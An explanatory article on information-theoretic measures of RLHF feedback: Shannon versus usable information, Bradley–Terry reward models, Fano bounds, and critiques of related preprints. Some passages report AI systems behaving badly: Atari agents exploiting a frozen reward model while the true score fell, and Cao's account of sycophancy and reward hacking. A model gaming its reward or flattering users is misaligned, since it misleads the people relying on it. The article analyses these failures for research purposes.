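# Usable Information and Shannon Information as Measures of Supervision Signals

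## What does it mean for feedback to carry information about what people want?

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down the behaviour they want as a formula, so they train on human judgements instead. People label a system's outputs, score them or pick the better of two, and training makes the system more likely to produce outputs that people judge favourably. Developers used the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. The labels, comparisons and scores form the *supervision signal*. The *intended target* is what the people giving feedback wanted judged, such as whether an answer is true, and the signal is a sometimes poor substitute for it.

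How well feedback conveys what people want depends partly on how much information it carries, which can be measured in two ways. *Shannon information*, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, is how much knowing a signal (here, the feedback) reduces uncertainty about a target (what people want), on average, with no limit on computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes an alternative, *usable information*, which counts only what a reader with stated limits can extract. A *reader* is anything that tries to predict the target from the signal, such as a person, a large model or a small statistical predictor.

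### One comparison, from target to policy

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give accurate medical answers. A labeller sees a question with two candidate answers, A and B, and has to choose one. The intended target for this comparison, T, is "yes" if A is the more accurate answer and "no" if B is.

The labeller's judgement may not match T, because an error can be hard to spot or the worse answer can be more pleasant to read. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says that a single preference mixes together helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labeller's culture and the framing of the comparison. Judgements also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 cases. Where they had first called one response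 only slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that a judgement is not a direct readout of T.

The dataset stores the recorded label, Y, which is usually coarser than the labeller's judgement. Lambert notes that early work on Claude collected preferences on an eight-point scale, but almost everyone trains on just "chosen" and "rejected". A strong preference and a marginal one then produce the same Y. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the study from which modern RLHF descends, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games. The researchers recorded a verdict of "equally good" as an even split and left out pairs that the labeller could not compare.

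The developer next trains a *reward model*, which scores outputs, to predict Y. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is typically a language model altered to produce a score. The model turns the question and an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation R, and a small linear layer converts R into a single score.

That collapse can lose distinctions between answers. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, found answers that a reward model separates clearly in R but scores almost identically. They trained chatbots with a method that moves answers' scores closer together when the answers are close in R, and gained up to 6.3 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions. The gain nearly disappeared when they measured closeness by the scores alone. Part of it remained when they measured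 closeness in the chatbot's own representations, so some of the benefit probably comes from general similarity of meaning rather than anything specific to preference.

Finally the score trains the chatbot, which researchers in this setting call the *policy*. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how heavily drift counts against the policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Human judgement reaches very little of this directly. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the learned reward had to cover the rest.

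Video games make it easier to see where learning from feedback fails, because results can be checked against the game score. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) distinguishes four causes of poor results: the labeller wants something other than a high game score, the labeller mislabels a pair, the reward model fails to fit the labels, or the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller penalised deaths, which do not affect the game score. In that game and two others, agents trained with a frozen reward model exploited its flaws, raising the predicted reward while the game score fell.

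### How a reward model learns from pairs

A label gives only the winner of a pair, whereas the policy needs a number for each answer. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual bridge in 1952. Their model assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of A winning depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 90% if the first option's score is about 2.2 higher, and to 99% if it is about 4.6 higher. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

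The developer fits the scores by training the reward model to lower its average *log loss* over the recorded comparisons. The log loss on one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If A won, the loss is 0.152 bits if the model had given A a 90% chance of winning, and 3.322 bits if it had given A 10%. (Software normally uses natural logarithms, which only rescales the numbers.) *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and its downstream effects, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

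The loss depends on Y but not on T. *CleanRM* (2026) explains how this affects feedback on single responses, such as clicks and likes. On examples where the label is often wrong, the wrong label dominates the update to the model, which then memorises the corrupted feedback instead of learning the underlying preference. Christiano and colleagues partly guarded against wrong labels by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap in scores. This helps with careless mistakes but not with a labeller who reliably prefers the wrong answer.

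### Counting information in bits

The same logarithm defines the basic quantities of information theory. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls log(1/p) the surprise of an event that has probability p. The *entropy* of T is the average surprise:

H(T) = Σ p(t) log₂(1/p(t))

A fair yes/no question has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question whose answer is certain has an entropy of 0. Entropy is also the lowest average log loss that any predictor can reach without evidence. *Conditional entropy*, H(T|Y), is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, once Y is known. Put as a prediction problem, it is the lowest average log loss for a predictor that sees Y and may use any rule whatever to interpret it. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

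I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y)

"Shannon information" refers to this quantity. It is never negative, and it is zero only when T and Y are independent. Y carries as much information about T as T does about Y.

Now put numbers on the medical comparison. Let A and B be equally likely to be the better answer, so that H(T) = 1 bit. Let the label agree with T 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. The best prediction after seeing the label puts 90% on the labelled answer. That prediction costs 0.152 bits nine times in ten and 3.322 bits one time in ten, so

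H(T|Y) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

and the label carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about T. An error rate of one in ten has destroyed nearly half the information, because nothing marks which labels are the wrong ones. Overconfidence would make things worse for the predictor. Putting 99% on the labelled answer raises the average loss to 0.677 bits.

Ninety per cent accuracy is a generous assumption for difficult material. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 comparisons, and pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time. If labellers independently mislabelled 10% of comparisons, two of them would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). This comparison is rough because agreement between labellers doesn't directly measure agreement with T. Experts can agree because they share a mistake,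 or disagree because they want different things.

One theorem completes the vocabulary. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, as when someone computes Z from Y alone. The *data processing inequality* then states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing a signal cannot raise its Shannon information about anything else. Suppose Z is produced from Y alone. The information Y and Z jointly carry about X equals the information Z carries plus whatever Y adds to it. It also equals the information Y carries, because Z adds nothing to Y. Since Y cannot add a negative amount, Z carries no more information about X than Y does.

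So reducing an eight-point rating to "chosen" and "rejected" can only lose information about T or leave it unchanged. A reward model's score carries no more information about T than R does, and R carries no more than the text of the question and answers. But the inequality does not limit the score to the information in Y, because the reward model takes the answers themselves as input and its training pools many labels. On a new pair, its score may therefore track T better than any single 90% label would.

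### Contained, extractable, acted on

The claim that feedback carries information about what people want could mean that the signal contains this information, that a given reader can extract it, or that the trained model acts on it.

A signal can contain information that its receiver cannot extract. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but an analyst who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing.

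A model can also extract information without acting on it. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested fast models that choose an agent's next step, such as whether to stop or buy. In cases constructed for the test, an action had failed and the current observation showed the failure, but the agent's own log recorded a success. The models still stopped, advanced or bought in 53–100% of these cases. Yet the researchers could often detect the failure with a *probe*, a small predictor trained on the models' internal states. On phone tasks where every log recorded a success, the probes scored 0.74–0.79 at telling failed steps from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.51–0.61 for the models' own outputs. In the other two task domains the probes scored 1.00, but so did a classifier that read only the input text, so those results show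 little more than that the evidence was plain. None of these were reward models, but a reward model also has an internal representation and an output computed from it.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports that two training runs collapsed until the models earned less reward than random play, yet probes could still read the state of the task from the models, with scores of 0.78 and 0.90.

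A model can also act on information that the available decoding methods fail to recover. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf in which internal vectors steered a model's output even though three decoding methods had all failed to recover the answer. This happened in only 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, but it is a reason for caution about null results, since a failed probe shows only that one kind of decoding method found nothing.

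Shannon information measures how much a signal contains about the target T, while usable information measures how much of that a given reader can extract. Shannon information is most conclusive when it is zero, because then no reader, however powerful, can recover T. Xu and colleagues accept the data processing inequality as a limit on communication channels, but consider it less appropriate for machine learning, where the aim is to compute better features from raw data. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains their concern in general terms, stating that a representation that encodes the target in a highly nonlinear way can have high total information but low usable information. Unlike Shannon information, usable information requires someone to choose the reader, and a poor choice gives a poor measurement.

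Neither Shannon information nor usable information measures whether a trained model acts on the information it could extract. Testing that requires an intervention. For example, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues changed the observation while keeping the log fixed, then measured how much the decision changed.

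## What can Shannon information prove about human feedback?

Shannon information can prove that feedback is inadequate. If labels carry too few bits about the intended target, no learner can recover the target from them, regardless of model size or training time. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) call such limits "algorithm-independent impossibility results" in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. The oldest tool for deriving them is *Fano's inequality*, which gives the minimum error rate that follows from a shortage of bits.

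### From missing bits to a minimum error

Suppose a reader sees the signal Y and guesses which of M possible targets a person had in mind. Let p be the probability that the guess is wrong. To clear up whatever uncertainty remains, someone could first ask whether the guess is right. The answer is worth at most h(p) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes/no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. If the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction p of the time, it remains to find the right target among the other M − 1, and that takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. Adding the two gives Fano's inequality:

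H(T|Y) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(M − 1)

Since h(p) never exceeds 1 bit, a looser but easier-to-use form follows. *EE376A Information Theory Lecture 12* (Weissman, Alkan and colleagues, 2015) proves both forms.

p ≥ (H(T|Y) − 1) / log₂ M

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to improve an email and could mean any of 16 equally likely things, so H(T) is 4 bits. The person then compares two drafts without error. One binary label carries at most 1 bit, so at least 3 bits stay unknown. By the looser form, any reader who has only that label will misjudge the intention with probability at least (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

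The true minimum error is much higher, at 0.875. The label splits the 16 intentions into two groups, and the reader can do no better than name one member of whichever group the label points to, which is right for only 2 of the 16 intentions. The full form of Fano's inequality raises the bound only slightly, to about 0.51. The inequality never overstates the minimum error, but it can greatly understate it because it takes account only of how many bits are missing. A reader who gives one intention a 49% chance and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15 is also missing 3 bits, but would be wrong only 51% of the time. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, obtain tighter bounds by replacing Shannon's conditional entropy with a wider family of entropies.

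### How many comparisons an intention takes

Real labels contain mistakes. A yes/no label that is right 90% of the time carries at most 0.531 bits. If the mistakes are independent, n such labels carry at most n × 0.531 bits between them. Seven comparisons supply no more than 3.72 bits, so conveying the 4 bits of the email example takes at least eight. Scarlett and Cevher show that the limit also holds when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. With seven comparisons the shortfall is 0.28 bits, which by the full form means an error of at least 2.7%. (The looser form gives a negative number here, and so no information.)

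Eight comparisons are necessary but may not be enough. Suppose that four yes/no questions would pin down the intention, and the person answers each of them twice. The second answer either confirms the first or produces a tie, so the reader still gets each question right only 90% of the time, and all four right 66% of the time. If a labeller repeats a mistake, the answers together supply less information than the sum of what each supplies alone. In unusual cases, answers with linked mistakes can supply more than that sum, because one answer helps the reader spot the error in another.

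The required number of comparisons grows slowly with the number of possibilities. Identifying one of a million equally likely intentions takes about 20 bits, which requires at least 38 comparisons. Preference datasets contain thousands of comparisons, so counting bits rarely rules anything out when they all bear on the same target. Limits on information matter more when each target gets only one or two labels, or when different targets produce identical labels.

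### Treating the labeller as a channel

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies Fano's inequality to human feedback in general. It is a preprint by an independent researcher and contains no experiments. Cao models the labeller as a channel with two stages. The labeller first compresses what they want into a judgement, then expresses the judgement as a label. Each stage has a capacity, the most information it can pass on in a given context. By the data processing inequality, the label can carry no more information about the target than the smaller of the two capacities. Averaging this limit over contexts gives the total capacity, C. Cao expects the first stage to be the usual bottleneck.

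The lower bound assumes M equally likely targets that call for different actions. Any action suits at most one target, and under every other target it incurs a loss of at least L. A learner that sees one label then has

average loss ≥ L × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

with C in bits, or zero if the right-hand side is negative. If the learner is simply right or wrong, L is 1. For the 16 intentions, a capacity of 1 bit gives the same floor of 0.5 as before, and a capacity of 0.531 bits gives 0.617.

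The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot get a model past the bound. This conclusion assumes that the learner receives one label per target and that the context gives no clue about which of the M targets applies. RLHF normally violates both assumptions, since many labels bear on a shared standard such as accuracy, and the text of two medical answers is evidence about which is more accurate. Six labels of 0.531 bits each, all about the same intention out of the 16, would be enough to bring the formula's floor to zero. The bound therefore fits a user who reveals a private wish through a single rating better than it fits a reward model trained on pooled comparisons.

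Cao pairs this floor with an upper bound from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a learner can do on new data than on its training data:

loss on new data ≤ training loss + √((D + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of labels, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution over models that training produces and an initial distribution chosen before seeing the data. Cao proves that the average of D is at most mC plus three terms, which account for the information the contexts give about the targets, the information the learner absorbs about the sample beyond the targets, and how well the initial distribution was chosen. The capacity C appears in both the floor and the upper bound, and Cao calls the range between them the Alignment Performance Interval.

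The upper bound is weak once C replaces D. The term mC grows as fast as the 2m in the denominator, so more data never reduces the gap it permits to zero. At 0.531 bits per label (0.368 in the natural-logarithm units of this formula), the permitted gap stays above √(0.368/2) = 0.43, where the worst possible loss is 1. A larger capacity also widens the permitted gap, although more informative feedback should help. Cao acknowledges that the two bounds apply to the same loss only under matched conditions. One way to meet these conditions is to score training by the expected true loss given each label, which requires knowing how labels relate to targets.

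Cao then proposes an explanation for *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. In this account, a model learns information about the targets from a dataset, along with noise and bias. Capacity limits how much it can learn about the targets, so once it reaches that limit, further optimisation fits the noise and bias, including labellers' regular habits. Cao considers this consistent with reports of sycophancy and *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what people wanted. The mechanism is plausible, but Cao does not estimate the capacity C for any labeller or show that a model has reached it. Sycophancy also has a simpler explanation that does not require a capacity limit. If labellers reliably favour answers that agree with them, a model will learn to agree, however much else the labels convey. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded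 Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) derives a similar capacity-based rule for how many comparisons RLHF needs, but acknowledges that the quantities in the rule are unknown for large language models.

### Do insufficient labels guarantee an error floor?

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026), also a preprint, argues more broadly that if human supervision is not *sufficient* for the target, a learner that depends on it will always have some avoidable error, however large the model or dataset. A signal is sufficient for the target if it leaves nothing more to learn about the target.

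The main theorem concerns *excess risk*, which is how much worse the trained model does on the true target than the best model available. It has three main assumptions:

1. All information about the target during training comes through human feedback.
2. With enough data, training finds a model that fits the feedback as well as possible.
3. The models that fit the feedback best fall short on the true target by at least some gap γ, which is greater than zero.

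The theorem's conclusion, that excess risk never settles below γ, is mostly contained in its third assumption, which does not follow from insufficiency. For example, labels that are wrong at random 10% of the time are not sufficient, because each leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about T. But a flexible enough model with enough data will learn which answer labellers favour nine times in ten. That answer is always the more accurate one, so the model's choices will contain no errors.

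The preprint also has an information-theoretic version, based on *rate–distortion theory*, which gives the fewest bits needed to keep average error down to a level D. For a balanced yes/no target, this minimum is 1 − h(D), so 0.531 bits implies an error of at least 10%. That is correct for a reader who has one label and nothing else, but Rodriguez Dominguez applies it to a trained model, which can pool many labels. According to another theorem, about RLHF, any human bias that varies between policies must lower true performance. This is false as stated, because a bias that gives extra credit to the best policy still leaves that policy ranked first.

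The experiments don't establish a floor either. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 human preference pairs and tested them on 300. With human labels alone, the models were 40%, 43% and 44% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. Reversing every prediction of the worst model would have raised its accuracy to 60%, which suggests a fault in the set-up more than a limit on human feedback. Mixing in scores from another language model gave 44–47%, still below chance. When the training set grew from 2,000 to 16,000 pairs, accuracy with human labels alone rose for all three models, and human labels alone beat the mixture in 4 of the 12 comparisons.

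In a test on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 70% with the human-feedback score alone to 100% with an added signal for whether the final answer was correct, which is what the test measured. A second source raises the highest achievable accuracy if it carries information about the target that the labels lack. Running a program to see if it works is one such source. The mathematics result illustrates this point, but it does not test whether human feedback alone leaves an error that cannot be removed.

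### Different targets, identical labels

One part of Rodriguez Dominguez's argument holds without a disputed assumption. If two targets produce labels with exactly the same probabilities in the same context, the labels carry zero information about which target is true, so no number of them can distinguish the two. No capacity needs to be estimated in this case.

This can happen even with the basic question of which of two models people prefer on average. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs pairs of populations that rank two models in opposite orders but produce identical data when each person makes only d comparisons. For d = 1, suppose everybody in one population picks model A over model B 55% of the time, which in the Bradley–Terry model is a score gap of 0.20 in A's favour. In the other population, nine people in ten pick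 A 61% of the time and the tenth picks it 1% of the time. A again wins 55% of comparisons overall, but the tenth person's dislike is so strong that the average gap is 0.06 in B's favour. A developer who asks each person once sees the same data in both cases. Asking people repeatedly would separate these two populations, but other pairs would then be indistinguishable.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves the same kind of result for datasets that cover many questions. If two models of people's preferences assign the same probabilities to binary labels, no finite sample of those labels can distinguish them. Anonymous comparisons still identify which way the group leans on each question. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always select the model people most prefer when given only which response won each comparison, however many comparisons there are. For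 instance, a list of wins does not show that a false answer to a critical medical question matters far more than a clumsy answer to another prompt. In these cases, more of the same labels cannot help, so a developer needs a different kind of feedback, such as how much better one response is.

### Why a high ceiling proves little

A low ceiling proves that information about the target is missing, but a high ceiling does not prove that a model has learned the target, partly because a ceiling is only a maximum. For example, a binary label can carry up to 1 bit, but a label chosen by a fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy and carries no information about which answer is better.

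Human labels can come close to coin flips for a reason that matters in practice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a theoretical preprint with two case studies, models the log-odds of a labeller's choice as

default tendency + β × (true difference in value)

where β reflects how much attention the labeller gives to the relevant difference. A 50–50 split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw that labellers rarely notice. Standard reward modelling treats both as a small difference in value. Information per label falls with the square of β, so labellers who pay a tenth of the attention must supply about a hundred times as many labels to settle which answer is better. Comparisons alone generally cannot separate value, attention and default tendency, so the labels don't reveal which situation the developer is in.

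Labels can carry information about which answer is better and still mostly favor the worse one. Labels that are wrong 90% of the time carry the same 0.531 bits as labels that are right 90% of the time, because a reader who knew about the reversal could flip them. A reward model trained to predict the mostly wrong labels doesn't flip them, so it learns to score the worse answer higher.

A reward model can also learn the wrong ranking from labels whose majorities are all correct. Xing gives an example with three items, and the effect is easy to reproduce. Let A be better than B and B better than C. Suppose that A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time because its advantage is hard to see, and B beats C 73% of the time because C's faults against B are obvious. With equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their total wins. B's two win rates add up to 1.18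 and A's to only 1.10, so the fitted reward puts B first. The three majorities give the correct order, but more data of the same kind would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong one. Xing also found that human votes between language models on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, contain cycles larger than sampling noise would explain, and no single score per model can reproduce these cycles.

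To prove that a model has kept the information, we have to measure its performance on the target. Fano's inequality can also be used in the other direction, to infer a minimum amount of information from an error rate. For a balanced yes/no target, Scarlett and Cevher show that a model with error rate p must have at least 1 − h(p) bits about it. A reward model that picks the more accurate medical answer in 90% of new comparisons therefore has at least 0.531 bits about accuracy, however its training labels were made. But someone has to establish which answers are more accurate, because agreement with more labels of the same kind would show only that the model predicts labellers.

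## How does usable information differ from Shannon information?

The encrypted messages described earlier show how the two measures differ. Xu and colleagues use RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public, so unlimited computation could recover the original message from the encrypted text. The original and encrypted texts therefore carry the same Shannon information about anything a reader might want to predict, such as whether the sender plans an attack. For a reader that cannot break the cipher, the encrypted text's usable information is close to zero. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting the text raises its usable information but not its Shannon information.

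Some ciphers do remove Shannon information. A one-time pad combines the message with a random secret key of the same length. Without the key, the encrypted text fits every message of that length equally well, so it carries zero bits about the message and no amount of computation would help. Usable information is at or near zero for both ciphers, so only Shannon information distinguishes a message that is present but too hard to recover from one that is absent.

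### Limiting the reader

Xu and colleagues write Y for what the reader predicts and X for the signal it receives. Y can be a recorded label or the intended target. A *predictive family*, V, is the set of prediction rules the reader may use. Each rule takes a value of X, or nothing, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. For example, V could be every logistic regression on two features, or every setting of the weights in a particular neural network.

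V has to satisfy one condition, *optional ignorance*, which means the reader can always ignore the signal. If a rule in V can output a set of probabilities, V must also contain a rule that outputs those probabilities whatever X is, even when X is missing. Many machine-learning models can ignore X by setting some weights to zero, and *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that neural networks fine-tuned with no frozen parameters satisfy the condition.

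Write f[x](y) for the probability that rule f gives to y after seeing x, and ∅ for seeing nothing. Then

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

E is the average over the true distribution of X and Y, and "inf" means the lowest value that rules in V can reach or get arbitrarily close to. So H_V(Y) is the reader's best average log loss without the signal, and H_V(Y|X) is its best average log loss with the signal. The difference, I_V(X→Y), is the usable information, also called *V-information*. Software often needs some input even when there is no signal, and *Conditional probing* (2021) shows that an arbitrary fixed input can replace ∅ without changing the result.

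In the earlier medical comparison, the label agrees with the more accurate answer 90% of the time. A reader who can put any probability on the labelled answer will choose 90% and get the full 0.531 bits of Shannon information. Suppose instead that the reader can express only three degrees of confidence in an answer: 1%, 50% and 99%. Without the label, its lowest average loss is 1 bit. With the label, its best rule is to put 99% on the labelled answer, which gives an average loss of 0.677 bits, so the same label provides only 0.323 bits of usable information.

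Usable information describes the best rule in V, which may not be the rule a particular model has learned. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems whose signals both fully determine a balanced yes/no outcome. Relative to a family that includes the right predictor, both signals have 1 bit of usable information, but one system never errs and the other is wrong half the time. The measure can also fail if V is badly chosen. If V's only rule gives zero probability to something that happens, both losses can be infinite, which makes their difference undefined.

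### Which properties carry over

Like Shannon information, usable information is never negative. The constant prediction that served the reader best without X is still available once X arrives, so seeing X cannot raise the best achievable loss. (The same difference for a single example, *pointwise usable information*, can be negative.)

This guarantee depends on optional ignorance. Suppose the labels are coin flips, and a reader must put 90% on the labelled answer whenever it sees a label. Its average loss is 0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 × 3.322 = 1.737 bits, compared with 1 bit for even odds without the label, so the formula would give −0.737 bits.

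If X and Y are independent, usable information is zero for every V. But unlike Shannon information, usable information can also be zero when X and Y are dependent. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* using cellular automata, which are rows of on/off cells that update by a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates, given the starting row. The starting row determines the result, so a reader with unlimited computation could predict it with certainty. The models quickly learned to predict the result under rule 15, improved gradually with more computation under rule 54, and made no progress under rule 30.

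Shannon information is also the same in both directions, whereas usable information can differ. Xu and colleagues give the example of a one-way function h, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. A reader with limited computing time can predict h(X) perfectly from X, but gains far less information about X from h(X).

Finzi and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in trained models. A transformer could predict the result of only eight updates of rule 30 from the starting row as well as is theoretically possible, but it fell short of the theoretical limit when predicting the starting row from the result. They also trained models on chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. Both versions contain the same Shannon information, but the version with the position first was harder to predict for models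 with enough computation to learn more than surface patterns. Their measure of difficulty, time-bounded entropy, differs slightly from H_V because it selects the model by its length as well as its loss. Rule 30 is also only conjectured to be one-way.

A larger V can give less usable information. Adding rules never raises either loss, but it may lower the loss without the signal by more than the loss with it.

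### Two special cases

Usable information equals Shannon information if V contains every possible rule. Xu and colleagues prove this by splitting a rule's average loss into the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which no rule can reduce, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the rule's. The divergence is zero when the rule's probabilities are correct, and an unrestricted V always contains such a rule.

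The other case applies to numerical ratings. Suppose the reader must predict with a normal (Gaussian) distribution whose variance is fixed at 1/2. It may choose only the mean, μ, which can depend on X through a linear function. The log loss on a rating y is then

−ln f[x](y) = (y − μ)² + ½ ln π

The constant ½ ln π cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. What remains is the reduction in average squared error:

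I_V(X→Y) = Var(Y) × R²

R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains, is the usable information for one particular reader. It is measured in *nats*, the unit that natural logarithms give; 1 bit is 0.693 nats.

### A preference that a logistic reader cannot detect

Limits on the reader also matter for preferences much simpler than a cipher. Suppose a labeller prefers the longer of two answers exactly when the question is complex, and the shorter one otherwise. Let L be +1 if answer A is longer and −1 if B is, and let C be +1 for a complex question and −1 for a simple one. There are four equally common cases:

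| Question | Longer answer | L | C | L × C | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | A | +1 | +1 | +1 | A |
| Complex | B | −1 | +1 | −1 | B |
| Simple | A | +1 | −1 | −1 | B |
| Simple | B | −1 | −1 | +1 | A |

Each answer wins half the time, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. L and C together determine the label, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it, but neither carries any on its own.

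A logistic reader computes a weighted sum, s = a + bL + cC, and predicts that the labeller will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). How well it does in each case depends on the *margin*, which is s if A is preferred and −s if B is. A positive margin means the reader favours the right answer. Adding the four margins gives

(a + b + c) − (a − b + c) − (a + b − c) + (a − b − c) = 0

The margins sum to zero for any choice of weights, so the reader can favour the right answer in some cases only by favouring the wrong one in others. A negative margin raises log loss more than an equal positive margin lowers it. The reader therefore does best by setting every weight to zero and predicting 50% each time. Its loss is then 1 bit, and its usable information is zero.

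If the product L × C is added as a third feature, the reader can put a weight of 5 on it and ignore everything else, which gives a margin of 5 in all four cases and an average loss of about 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

A reward model has the same difficulty if its score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's length and the question's complexity. When the model compares two answers to the same question, complexity adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the difference. A reward model avoids this difficulty if it can let the effect of length depend on complexity.

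The usable information is exactly zero only because the cases are balanced. If 80% of questions are complex, the Shannon information is still 1 bit, but the logistic reader gets 0.278 bits by learning that the labeller usually prefers longer answers. That rule is wrong on every simple question, so a reader can get some usable information without finding the labeller's rule.

### How processing creates usable information

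The product L × C is computed entirely from L and C, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add Shannon information about the label, and the features carry 1 bit both with and without it. But adding the product raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, so usable information does not obey this inequality. The reader hasn't changed, since it could have had three inputs from the start, with the third fixed at zero until the product was filled in.

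The inequality fails because a limited reader may be unable to do the processing itself. An unlimited reader can always do it, so it can predict from the raw signal anything it can predict from the processed signal. A logistic reader, however, cannot multiply two features, so supplying their product lets it make predictions it could not make before. Processing that the reader could do itself does not help. For example, rescaling the features or taking weighted sums of them cannot raise a logistic reader's usable information, because it can adjust its own weights to the same effect.

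The inequality fails because the reader is restricted, not because of log loss in particular. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves that the inequality holds for any loss with a finite set of possible actions, provided the reader may use any decision rule.

Xu and colleagues describe usable information as violating the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* says that useful features do not violate it, because they only make existing information easier to use. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and doesn't extend to usable information.

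This helps explain why computation can be valuable even when it adds no outside data. Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play starting from only the rules of the game. By Shannon's measure, a deterministic calculation from the rules cannot add information. They trace the apparent paradox to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation, since such an observer could work out all the consequences of the rules.

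Processing can also make a signal less usable, as encryption does. A pseudorandom generator has a similar effect when it expands a short random seed into a long string of bits. The string's Shannon entropy is no greater than the seed's, but Finzi and colleagues prove that for any polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, any practical one), the string is almost as unpredictable as a truly random string of the same length.

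### Processing also helps when examples are scarce

Processing can help a reader that has the right rule available but too few examples to find it. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) study a classifier that separates two classes of data points. Each class forms a cloud in a high-dimensional space, and the clouds have the same shape but different centres. The classifier estimates each centre by averaging that class's training examples, then assigns a new point to the class with the nearer centre. With unlimited training data it becomes the optimal classifier, and Turgeman and Tirer prove that no processing can reduce the optimal classifier's error.

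With a finite training set, processing the data can reduce the error. Turgeman and Tirer project the data onto fewer dimensions while keeping the direction that separates the two class centres. They derive a formula that closely approximates the error when the number of dimensions is large, and prove that the projection lowers the error given by this formula for every finite training set with equal numbers from each class. For example, if the projection cuts 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 and the centres are three standard deviations apart, the formula gives an error of 26% before the projection and 20% after it with 100 examples per class. With 5,000 per class, the error falls only from 7.5% to 7.1%, and the optimal classifier's error is 6.7%.

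In this model, the projection helps because it removes irrelevant dimensions, each of which adds noise to the estimated centres. Shannon information stays the same because the true odds of each class depend only on where a point lies along the line between the centres, and the projection preserves that position. Usable information for a logistic reader also stays the same, because a logistic rule can express the correct odds even before the projection. I_V does not measure the benefit of removing noise because its definition assumes that the reader finds the best rule in V.

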